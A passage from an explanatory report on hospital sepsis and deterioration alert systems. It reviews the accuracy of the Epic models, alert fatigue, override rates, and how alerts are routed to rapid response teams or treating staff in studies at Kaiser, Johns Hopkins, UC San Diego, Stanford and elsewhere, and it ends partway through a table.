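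Michigan was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model, covering 922,754 patients or hospital stays, and found an area under the curve of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals, which had used thresholds of 5, 6 and 8.

### What the second version changed

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that uses a different kind of learned model and that a hospital can retrain on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the sites fairly, they set the threshold at each site to give a sensitivity of 60%.

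| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, the old one had a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. When the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the new version's accuracy fell only slightly. When it was right, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the site.

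The thresholds in the table range from 14 to 37. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases at Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had far more alerts at Michigan's. Oregon's false-positive rate is three times MetroHealth's, but a larger share of its alerts are correct because sepsis is over three times as common there.

The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves some patients out. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit if a blood count isn't back yet, and the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that window. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. For the patients, these cases are misses, and counting them that way lowers the model's sensitivity there to about 42%.

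The measured rate of false alerts depends on how one counts them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new version in silent mode, without retraining it, for 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They first counted once per stay, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. The positive predictive value was 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. They then checked every hour whether a high score in the past two hours preceded sepsis in the next eight. By that count, the positive predictive value was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

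If a patient's score crosses the threshold on Monday and the patient develops sepsis on Thursday, the count per stay leaves Monday's alert out of the false alerts, even though somebody had to answer it that day. The hourly count includes that alert and every repeat as false alerts. Few hospitals would page a nurse every hour about the same patient, so the hourly figure of 24 to 1 is close to the worst case, but the count per stay understates the number of false alerts.

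The measured performance of a sepsis alert also depends on how sepsis is defined. In 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that a locally trained model's accuracy and warning time varied substantially with the definition. Earlier research cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reported positive predictive values from 5.8% to 54% for sepsis alerts in emergency departments, and differing definitions probably explain part of this wide range.

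### How fatigue arises

False alerts take up staff time and can also lead staff to leave true alerts unanswered. On the ward with 400 patients, the lower threshold gives 4 true alerts a day and the higher one gives 2.4. If staff answer every alert at the higher threshold but fewer than 60% at the lower one, the lower threshold helps fewer patients despite its better sensitivity.

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for alert fatigue. One is desensitisation, in which people stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. The other is overload, in which people get so much information that they can't pick out what matters. Desensitisation would call for replacing old alerts or changing how they look, while overload would call for sending fewer useless alerts.

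*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders (for example, to offer a vaccine) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

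The evidence favoured overload, although clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. Instead, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each extra reminder per visit. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in that share. After overriding a reminder, clinicians overrode its repeats 88% of the time.

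To look for desensitisation, the researchers followed six new reminders from their launch. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because it became less relevant as the season went on and patients got vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are not many, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Desensitisation may well be real for some alerts. The evidence for overload is stronger, but it rests on comparisons between clinicians, and those who get many reminders may differ in ways that the records don't capture.

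*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a smaller survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital, found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This fits the finding that hours of work are not the main problem.

People may also be responding sensibly to alerts that are usually false. In experiments on probability matching, people respond to a signal about as often as it is right. A nurse who has learned that 17% of alerts are true might answer 17% of them. If she can't tell which alerts are true, she will reach, on average, fewer than one of the four patients the system correctly flagged that day.

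Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 alarms that correctly identified ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

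These alarms react only to a patient's present state, but a new predictive alert competes with them for the same nurses' attention. Patients can die when staff miss alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in a well-known hospital in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing.

Wards with wearable sensors are starting to have the same problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from these devices, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. Staff at some hospitals had turned alarms off because nurses had previously been unable to keep up with them.

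The number of alerts isn't the only problem. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* complained about bad timing, such as a pop-up that appears when a doctor opens a chart for some other purpose. One participant reported no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them, so a hospital that measured only fatigue would wrongly count those alerts as a success.

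### When an override is correct

Hospitals often judge alerts by their override rate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of prescription alerts and found that clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of the alerts.

A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue. On the ward with 24 alerts a day, a perfect team would check every patient, treat the 4 who were deteriorating and override the other 20 alerts, a rate of 83%. An exhausted team that dismissed 20 alerts at random would have the same rate, but would miss more than 3 of the 4 deteriorating patients on average. To tell these teams apart, somebody has to examine the alerts they overrode.

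Reviewers in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected compared overrides with guidelines and patients' charts to judge whether they were appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. For allergy warnings, it was at least 63% in every study that reported a figure. For drug interactions, it ranged from 0% to 95%, which is too wide to reflect prescribing alone and suggests that reviewers applied different standards. Common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

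How often prescribers override alerts is only loosely related to how often they are wrong to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts from the 62 primary care prescribers who overrode the most, and 68% of these overrides were appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined warnings about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers overrode 78% of these warnings, and only 29% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. Prescribers who received more than 20 of the warnings overrode 90.5% of them, while those who received fewer overrode an average of 70%, which is consistent with alert overload.

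All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked for harm from drugs found more of it after inappropriate overrides. Nearly all this research concerns prescriptions, where the doctor often has information that the software lacks, such as that the patient has taken the same pills for years. With a deterioration alert, clinicians may not know whether an override was right until someone has seen the patient. Alerts dismissed without a visit or a look at the chart are therefore more worrying than the override rate itself.

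### Ways to reduce fatigue and what they cost

**Suppression after a recent alert.** The simplest measure is to limit repeat alerts about the same patient. At Duke, the software sends no more pages about a patient for six hours after the first. The hospital worked with the nurses who receive the pages to lengthen this period from four hours. Nearly two-thirds of pages still concerned a patient the software had already flagged (3,966 pages for 1,437 hospital stays).

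In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, a simulated eight-hour pause after each alert greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false. The pause can also block alerts that staff need. If an alert at 8 am sends a nurse to a patient who turns out to be well, and the patient deteriorates at noon, the system will stay silent until 4 pm, and staff may assume the patient's score is low. Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour pause cut the hourly area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off an early alert, which then blocks the alert they need later.

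That result probably overstates the damage, because a nurse who answered the first alert may still be monitoring the patient. It is still a good reason to keep pauses short. A hospital could also let an alert through during the pause if the score jumps, though staff would then receive some extra pages.

**Tiers of urgency.** PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide on a US government patient-safety website, recommends ranking alerts by severity and making the serious ones look different. This works only if alerts with high scores are more often right, and some evidence suggests they are. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012) built a system that flagged unusual treatment decisions after heart surgery and asked 15 critical-care specialists to judge its alerts. The share judged useful ranged from 25% to 66% and was highest for the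 most unusual decisions.

Dividing alerts into tiers can harm patients in the lower tier. If the ward with 400 patients treats its 6 highest-scoring alerts as urgent, the other 17 contain 1.6 true ones. If staff start to ignore those 17, the ward loses 40% of its true alerts, exactly as if it had raised the threshold, but its reported sensitivity stays at 50%.

PSNet also advises hospitals to let only severe alerts interrupt staff, and research on interruptive alerts gives this advice some support. In one randomised trial, *Lessons Learned from Sepsis Microlearning Intervention* (2025), a large academic health system attached a short lesson on sepsis care to an alert in the electronic record. The alert fired more than 30,000 times, but staff opened the lesson only 30 times, and patients did not get antibiotics any sooner.

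The researchers concluded that a disruptive alert was a poor way to reach the nurses they wanted to teach. That seems right, but the trial didn't compare it with a quieter method, and few people would stop for a lesson in the middle of a shift, however it was delivered. The overload findings support passive delivery more than this trial does. With passive delivery, the number of missed alerts depends on how often staff look. If the ward puts its lower-tier alerts on a worklist and staff check it in time for only half of those patients, they miss 0.8 true alerts a day.

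**Retiring useless alerts.** Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, after which its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. This may not mean that alert fatigue eased, because removing alerts that pharmacists always override lowers the rate even if their behaviour doesn't change. For example, if they override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will still override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%. Even so, the pharmacists would be spared 50 interruptions, which is a benefit in itself.

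Unless an alert is always wrong, removing it will eventually lead to a missed case. PSNet notes that software developers have been reluctant to remove alerts because they fear being liable for such cases. A safer start is to exclude patients whom the alert can't help. Duke, for instance, stopped paging nurses about patients on comfort care, who no longer receive treatment meant to prolong their lives. The Veterans Affairs health system combined several such measures with training for its primary care doctors and achieved what PSNet calls a small but meaningful reduction in alerts.

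All these measures have less evidence behind them than their popularity suggests. Most studies count alerts or overrides, and few measure whether staff then reached more of the patients who needed them. Some hospitals have someone, such as a nurse, screen alerts before they reach the ward, so that a person with time set aside for the task deals with the false ones.

Only a more accurate model reduces false alerts without missing more patients. At a sensitivity of 60%, the first version of the Epic model produced 6 to 13 false alerts for each true one in the four health systems, and the second produced 3 to 7. In August 2025, three years after the second version came out, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

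## Who receives the alert and what happens next

A hospital also has to decide whether each alert goes to a separate team or to the nurse or doctor already treating the patient.

Each choice of recipient has a drawback. The nurse caring for the woman on the surgical ward knows how she looked this morning but has other patients to see, and her doctor may be in the operating theatre. A critical-care nurse from a separate team may be free to come but has never met the woman and still needs her doctor to change the treatment.

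### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

The most detailed evidence on separate teams comes from Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which has 21 hospitals. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor estimates how likely each ward patient is to die on the ward or move unexpectedly to intensive care within 12 hours. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) report in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* that the alert threshold is a risk of 8%, at which the model has a sensitivity of 49% and issues one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

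Kaiser began with a pilot at two hospitals in 2013, where ward clinicians could see the scores on dashboards. For the wider rollout it took the scores off the dashboards and put a nurse working remotely between the model and each hospital's rapid response team, as Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020), in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*, describe. An alert now leads to these steps:

1. A remote nurse reads the patient's record. Someone is on duty for this day and night.
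2. If the record supports the alert, the remote nurse contacts the rapid response nurse at the patient's hospital, and they review the case together.
3. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the patient's doctor.
4. The doctor can start urgent treatment, which may include a move to intensive care, or ask for a palliative care consultation, or both.
5. The remote nurse goes back to the record to check that the assessment took place.

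The rapid response nurse has three hours from the alert to assess the patient, consult the doctor and enter a standard note, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023). Nurses have done so for more than 90% of alerts. If no note appears, the remote nurse notices. The published protocol doesn't name a second doctor to call if the first doesn't respond.

Three hours is slow compared with NEWS2, under which the woman's nurse would call the medical team immediately. Kaiser can accept the delay because its model is designed to give 12 hours' warning.

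The workload is also light. Kaiser's system handles about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two per hospital per day. Each hospital sets aside the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses, which is exactly enough to keep one on duty at all times (168 hours a week divided by 40). These nurses have no regular patients and also visit high-risk patients on their own initiative. A hospital that had no such nurse before would probably have become safer by adding one, even if the model were useless.

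Hiding the scores from ward staff has another advantage under the additive rule, because they can't relax over a low score they never see. They may still assume that somebody would have called if something were wrong.

### What happened to deaths at Kaiser

Kaiser switched the programme on at the remaining 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues used hospital records to identify patients who would have triggered an alert at hospitals not yet running the system, and compared them with patients who did trigger one.

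| | No programme yet | Programme running |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays reaching the threshold | 28,462 | 15,487 |
| Admitted to intensive care | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 20.4% | 15.8% |

After adjusting for age, illness, time trends and other differences, the researchers estimated a relative risk of death of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90) and an absolute difference of 3.8 percentage points, or about one death avoided for every 26 stays with an alert.

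As in the Houston stroke trial, the staggered start helps rule out general improvement over time. But Kaiser randomised the order of only the first three hospitals and set the order of the rest for practical reasons. Before adjustment, deaths fell at all 19 hospitals, but the first six accounted for three-quarters of the hospital stays while the programme was running.

Among patients who never reached the threshold, the risk of death barely changed (relative risk 0.97, interval 0.93 to 1.02). These patients should also have benefited if care had been improving everywhere, so a general time trend is unlikely to explain most of the result. The comparison is much weaker evidence against an effect from extra nurses and training, which would mainly help the sickest patients.

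The researchers also looked for changes in care that might explain the lower mortality, but found no clinically significant difference in vital-sign checks, treatments or decisions about resuscitation. Patients may have got the same treatments sooner, but the records didn't show exactly when clinicians acted after an alert. Escobar and colleagues also say they can't rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture. Their study is fairly good evidence that the whole programme saved lives, but weak evidence that the model was responsible.

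### Direct alerts to rapid response teams

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, sends alerts directly to its rapid response team, without a remote nurse. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores patients from 31 items in the record, including vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and sends an alert to the team's phones when the score passes 60 (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

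The software holds back the notification if the patient is already getting intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or sepsis alert in the past six hours. As with Duke's pause, a patient who gets worse within those six hours depends on the ward staff to call for help.

The system's researchers published their results in the journal NEJM AI in July 2026. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, before and after the change.

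| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid response team called | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

The adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.82, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Mortality did not change among patients just below the threshold. As at Kaiser, this makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation, though staff training focused on patients with high scores could produce the same pattern.

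An effect this large is hard to explain by extra visits alone. An odds ratio of 0.82 corresponds to a fall in mortality from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The team saw about 12 more patients per 100, so if those visits accounted for the whole benefit, more than one in four would have to have prevented a death. Some of the benefit may have come from seeing other patients earlier, and some probably had nothing to do with the notifications.

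Pennic writes that the study proved the notifications drove the reduction. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) more cautiously credits a combination of staff education, greater clinical awareness, alerts in the electronic record and the automatic notifications. It had also piloted the system at its academic hospital for some time before extending it to the other ten hospitals. A before-and-after study of these combined measures can't show what any one of them contributed.

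A notification also doesn't guarantee a visit. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, says the system automatically activates the team, yet 62.5% of high-risk stays had no rapid response call even after the change. Some of those patients were no doubt on comfort care or already in intensive care, but a hospital copying this design should find out what happened to the rest.

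Smaller studies of the same route had mixed results. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* compared two ward areas of a British hospital before and after software began sending abnormal vital signs to the rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 8.1% of patients (173 of 2,139) to 6.5% (147 of 2,263). Escobar and colleagues discuss only one randomised trial of this route, by Kollef and colleagues in 2014, which found shorter hospital stays but no change in deaths or intensive care admissions. That trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study, so it could easily have missed a benefit of the size Kaiser reported.

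### Johns Hopkins's TREWS and the problem of who answers

Escobar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bedoya and colleagues in which a hospital automated the National Early Warning Score and showed the alerts to ward staff. Deaths and intensive care admissions didn't change, and the nurses largely ignored the score.

Johns Hopkins's Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) got much more attention from clinicians. It looks for sepsis and alerts the staff treating the patient, who open a page in the record and enter whether they think the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital where, at clinicians' request, the developers made the software wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting.

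TREWS issued 31,591 alerts across 469,419 visits to five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 53% of them within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. These are good figures for an alert of this kind, but clinicians never evaluated the remaining 11%, or about 3,500 alerts.

In 2022, Adams and colleagues reported on patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they got antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when confirmation came later or not at all. Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study can't show what would have happened without TREWS.

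The comparison could also favour prompt confirmation even if the alert did nothing. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with sepsis, half have obvious symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and half have vague symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the vague ones.

| | Obvious cases | Vague cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt confirmation | 400 | 200 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 13.3% |
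| Late or none | 100 | 300 | 10 + 60 = 70 | 17.5% |

Prompt confirmation appears to cut mortality by 4.2 points, even though this example was constructed so that it has no effect on anyone. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were, which removes this distortion only to the extent that the records capture its causes. The records may not show that a doctor found a case unclear or that a ward was busy that afternoon.

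A Korean trial published in January 2026 has the same weakness. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, 2,906 ward patients had an alert, and staff were free to act on it or not. The researchers compared the 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the remaining 1,497. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group (about 15 patients) and 2.07% of the second (about 31).

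The 24-hour window adds another bias, because a patient who arrests three hours after an alert, before anyone has come, automatically falls into the no-response group. Counting such patients as usual care makes the response look more protective than it was.

### COMPOSER at UC San Diego

In December 2022, the University of California San Diego switched on COMPOSER, a sepsis model, in its two emergency departments. The hospital chose to send the alerts to nurses because they open patients' records most often, while a doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and not open a given record for some time. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes what the nurse sees.

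COMPOSER calculates a risk score every hour. If the score is above the threshold, a message listing the main reasons for it appears when the nurse next opens the patient's record. The nurse chooses one of three answers: no infection suspected, treatment or tests already under way, or "will notify MD immediately", which comes with a chat link to the doctor. Nurses chose the last answer for more than half of alerts and closed the record without answering about 6% of the time. There were 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse, so alert fatigue was unlikely.

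Boussina and colleagues found that 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in the five months after the switch to COMPOSER. Their statistical model predicted that 11.4% would have died without it (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The difference of 1.9 percentage points is equivalent to 22 fewer deaths.

More than half of that difference depends on the model correctly predicting that mortality would otherwise have risen. The death rate in the two years before was 10.3%, so the observed drop was only 0.8 points. A rise is plausible, since most of the five months were in winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse. Mortality fell significantly at the hospital that mainly serves poorer patients but did not change significantly at the other.

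The study counts contain another reason for caution.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 705 | 145 |
| Patients with sepsis | 5,065 | 1,152 |
| Patients with sepsis per day | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Mortality among them | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Sepsis deaths per day | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The number of deaths per day stayed the same, while the number of patients with sepsis went up. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for blood cultures and at least four days of antibiotics. If an alert leads doctors to order both for patients who are less ill, more people count as having sepsis and the death rate among them falls, even if the alert saves no one. The alert may not have had this effect, since winter could also have brought in more patients and measures of illness were almost identical in the two periods. Counting deaths among everyone who came to the emergency department would have avoided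 this problem.

The evidence that care changed is stronger. Staff completed the sepsis bundle, a standard set of tasks, for 53.4% of patients, compared with a predicted 48.4%. The bundle includes a lactate test, blood cultures before antibiotics, antibiotics within three hours, and fluids for those who need them. Patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify the doctor, though nurses presumably said so for the patients who looked sickest.

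### Trials that decided by chance who got alerts

The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia avoids several of these problems. It took place on 45 wards in five hospitals and used the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (qSOFA), a much simpler score than COMPOSER. qSOFA gives one point each for a breathing rate of at least 22, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and confusion or reduced consciousness. Two points set off an alert. The woman on the surgical ward would have scored only one at 2 pm, for her breathing, so she would have had no alert.

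All the wards began in silent mode, with the alerts hidden from staff. Every two months, five more wards, chosen in random order, began showing the alerts to staff, according to *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. Each alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor, and NEJM Journal Watch reports that the hospitals expected them to acknowledge it, document it and act if necessary.

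*Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (Solomon, 2024) describes a trial with 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts and 30,613 on wards without them. The adjusted relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93) for patients on the wards with visible alerts. Patients with a visible alert were also more likely to have a lactate test and an order for intravenous fluids, so there is a visible link between the alert and the outcome.

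SCREEN counted deaths among all patients on the wards, including those without alerts, so an alert couldn't improve the result merely by changing who counted as having sepsis. SCREEN's effect is also larger than it looks beside Kaiser's, because Kaiser's relative risk of 0.84 applies only to the small group who reached the threshold. Across all its ward patients, Kaiser's programme avoided about 3 deaths per 1,000, or roughly 5% of the total, compared with 15% in SCREEN.

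That is a large effect for a three-item score, and two features of the trial may have contributed to it. First, the hospitals trained ward staff about the alerts, so the trial tested alerts and training together. Second, in a stepped-wedge trial, most of the time with alerts falls late in the trial. This one ran from October 2019 to July 2021, through the first waves of Covid-19, when patients and care were changing quickly. The researchers adjusted for time, and randomizing the order in which wards started using alerts helps, but the result depends on that adjustment more than usual.

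NEJM Journal Watch describes a second randomised trial with a similar result. It tested an early warning system based on nurses' record-keeping, on the theory that nurses chart more when they are worried. Researchers randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or not. Mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Unexpected transfers to intensive care were about a quarter more common with the system. Those extra transfers may be part of how it saved lives, so a hospital can't treat fewer transfers as a goal in every setting.

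*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews a smaller trial in Thailand, where 68% of emergency patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learned alert, compared with about 60% without it. Faster treatment is an intermediate result, and whether it saves lives depends on how many of those patients needed antibiotics that urgently.

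### A page for unfinished work

*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (Leisman, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of what should happen after a clinician accepts an alert. At a large American hospital, a message in the patient's record warned of possible sepsis. Patients entered the trial only if a clinician answered "yes, sepsis possible", according to Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *Effect of Automated Real Time Feedback on Early Sepsis Care*.

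Software then monitored the 3,269 patients' records and paged clinicians who were at risk of missing the three-hour deadline for the sepsis bundle. The hospital turned the pages on and off in alternate weeks. Registries list the trial as randomised, but alternating weeks is a weaker design than randomising them, because staff can work out which kind of week it is. Alternation does control well for time trends and staffing, since the same people worked in both kinds of week within the same year.

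The pages led clinicians to order and deliver more of the recommended care. The trial was too small to determine whether this affected deaths, so its mortality result is not evidence against a benefit. In *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), a pooled analysis of emergency department alerts, 14% of patients died. A trial would need about 8,900 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from that rate to 12%. The paging trial had little more than a third of that number.

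Many of the patients turned out not to need the treatment. Doctors often stopped antibiotics early, and cultures often grew nothing. Paging someone about unfinished tasks makes care more complete whether or not the original suspicion was right.

### SEPTIC and the choice between nurse and doctor

An alert to the treating staff can go to the nurse, the prescriber, or both. SEPTIC, a two-part American trial, compares these options. *Pragmatic, multicentre, factorial, randomised controlled trial of sepsis electronic prompting* (2025) sets out its protocol.

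| | Inpatients | Emergency patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 12,284 | 25,668 |
| Groups | 4 | 4 |

In the four groups, the alert goes to the nurse, the prescriber, both or neither. Patients qualify if they meet the criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), an older screen based on temperature, pulse, breathing and white blood cells. The surgical patient would qualify at 2 pm on her temperature, pulse and breathing.

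Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients* describes software that withholds the prescriber's alert if sepsis treatment is already on order, and the nurse's alert if staff have already collected the samples or completed the treatment. So if a prescriber has ordered antibiotics but nobody has given them, the software can still alert the nurse but not the prescriber.

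This factorial design lets researchers make two comparisons with one set of patients. To test the nurse's alert, they compare all patients whose nurse received one with all patients whose nurse didn't. For inpatients, that means about 6,100 in each group if the groups are equal. They test the prescriber's alert the same way. They can also see whether two alerts work better than one, or whether each recipient leaves the work to the other.

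SEPTIC has not yet settled the matter. In May 2026 the trial's registry entry, as copied by Syfrah, listed only the protocol as a publication. The trial's design may also make alerts look less useful than they are, because the same nurse may look after patients in different groups. An alert about one patient may make the nurse more watchful with the others, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

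### Comparing the two routes

The Epic Deterioration Index allows a rare comparison of different ways to route alerts from the same score, because Stanford sends its alerts to the treating staff. When a patient's estimated risk of deteriorating in the next 6 to 18 hours passes 20%, the software messages the patient's nurse and the junior doctors on duty. According to a Stanford handout, the nurse and a more experienced colleague then assess the patient and check whether the alert makes sense. Next, the nurse and doctors discuss the nurse's concerns, the likely cause and the plan, in person or by phone.

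*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) tested this at four Stanford units with 9,938 patients. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These patients are nearly alike apart from the alert, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert and the response to it. The design also largely rules out time trends as an explanation, because patients on both sides of the threshold were in hospital during the same months.

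Patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely than those just below it to have a rapid response call, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1 points) and applies only to patients near the threshold.

Rapid response calls rose at RWJBarnabas, and the hospitals took that as a sign of success. At Stanford, calls were part of the outcome the researchers hoped to reduce. Both readings can be right, because a separate team helps by coming more often, while treating staff who act early may make its visit unnecessary. But calls would also fall if a ward became slower to ask for help. A hospital comparing alerts to a separate team with alerts to treating staff should therefore count deaths and cardiac arrests, not rapid response calls.

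The studies differ widely in how well they isolate the effect of an alert on deaths.

| Study | Comparison | Result for deaths | What else could explain it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | Staggered rollout | Relative risk 0.84 | Extra nurses, training, culture | Moderate |
| RWJBarnabas | Before and after | Odds ratio 0.82 | Training, other alerts, time trend | Low to moderate |
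| TREWS | Prompt or late answer | 3.3 points lower | Which patients got prompt answers | Low |
| COMPOSER | Before and after | 1.9 points lower than predicted | Season, more mild cases, awareness | Low |
| SCREEN | Random order of wards | Relative risk 0.85 | Training, part of the time trend | Fairly high |
| Paging trial | Alternate weeks | Too few patients to tell | – | High for orders only |
| SEPTIC | Random, four groups | None published | – | – |

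Outcomes can improve as much on a ward without an alert as on one with it. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* examined 12 groups that had deployed deterioration models. Deaths fell in four of the five groups that reported them, but the fall was statistically significant only in the study by Winslow and colleagues. In that study, mortality also fell significantly among patients who had no alert, which suggests that training, new working habits or the attention of a research project contributed to the improvement. Kaiser's and RWJBarnabas's results are more convincing partly because patients below the alert threshold did not show the same fall in mortality.

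This evidence does not establish that either route is better. The strongest evidence of fewer deaths is for alerts to treating staff, but the largest programmes with good results use separate teams. *Mount Sinai's AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports on a study of 2,740 patients, but the study did not compare the two routes. It compared patients whose alerts went to either ward staff or a rapid response team with patients whose alerts nobody received.

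The choice may depend on staffing. A separate team can screen out false alerts, but each handover can fail. If an alert passes from a remote nurse to a rapid response nurse, then to a doctor, then to treatment, and each of the three handovers works 95% of the time, about 86% of alerts lead to treatment. Alerts sent to the treating nurse need fewer handovers, but the nurse has to fit them around everything else on the shift. Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, and Escobar and colleagues warn that many hospitals could not do the same. A small hospital with no spare critical-care nurse at night is probably better off with a well-organised alert to the ward than with a team it cannot staff.

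### What a complete escalation path specifies

Whichever route a hospital chooses, it has to write down an escalation path. The path should specify who gets the alert, what they should do, how soon they must respond, who gets the alert next if they don't, and where to record the decision. Published accounts of the systems above often omit some of these details, as the dashes show.

| System | First recipient | Expected action | Deadline | If nobody acts |
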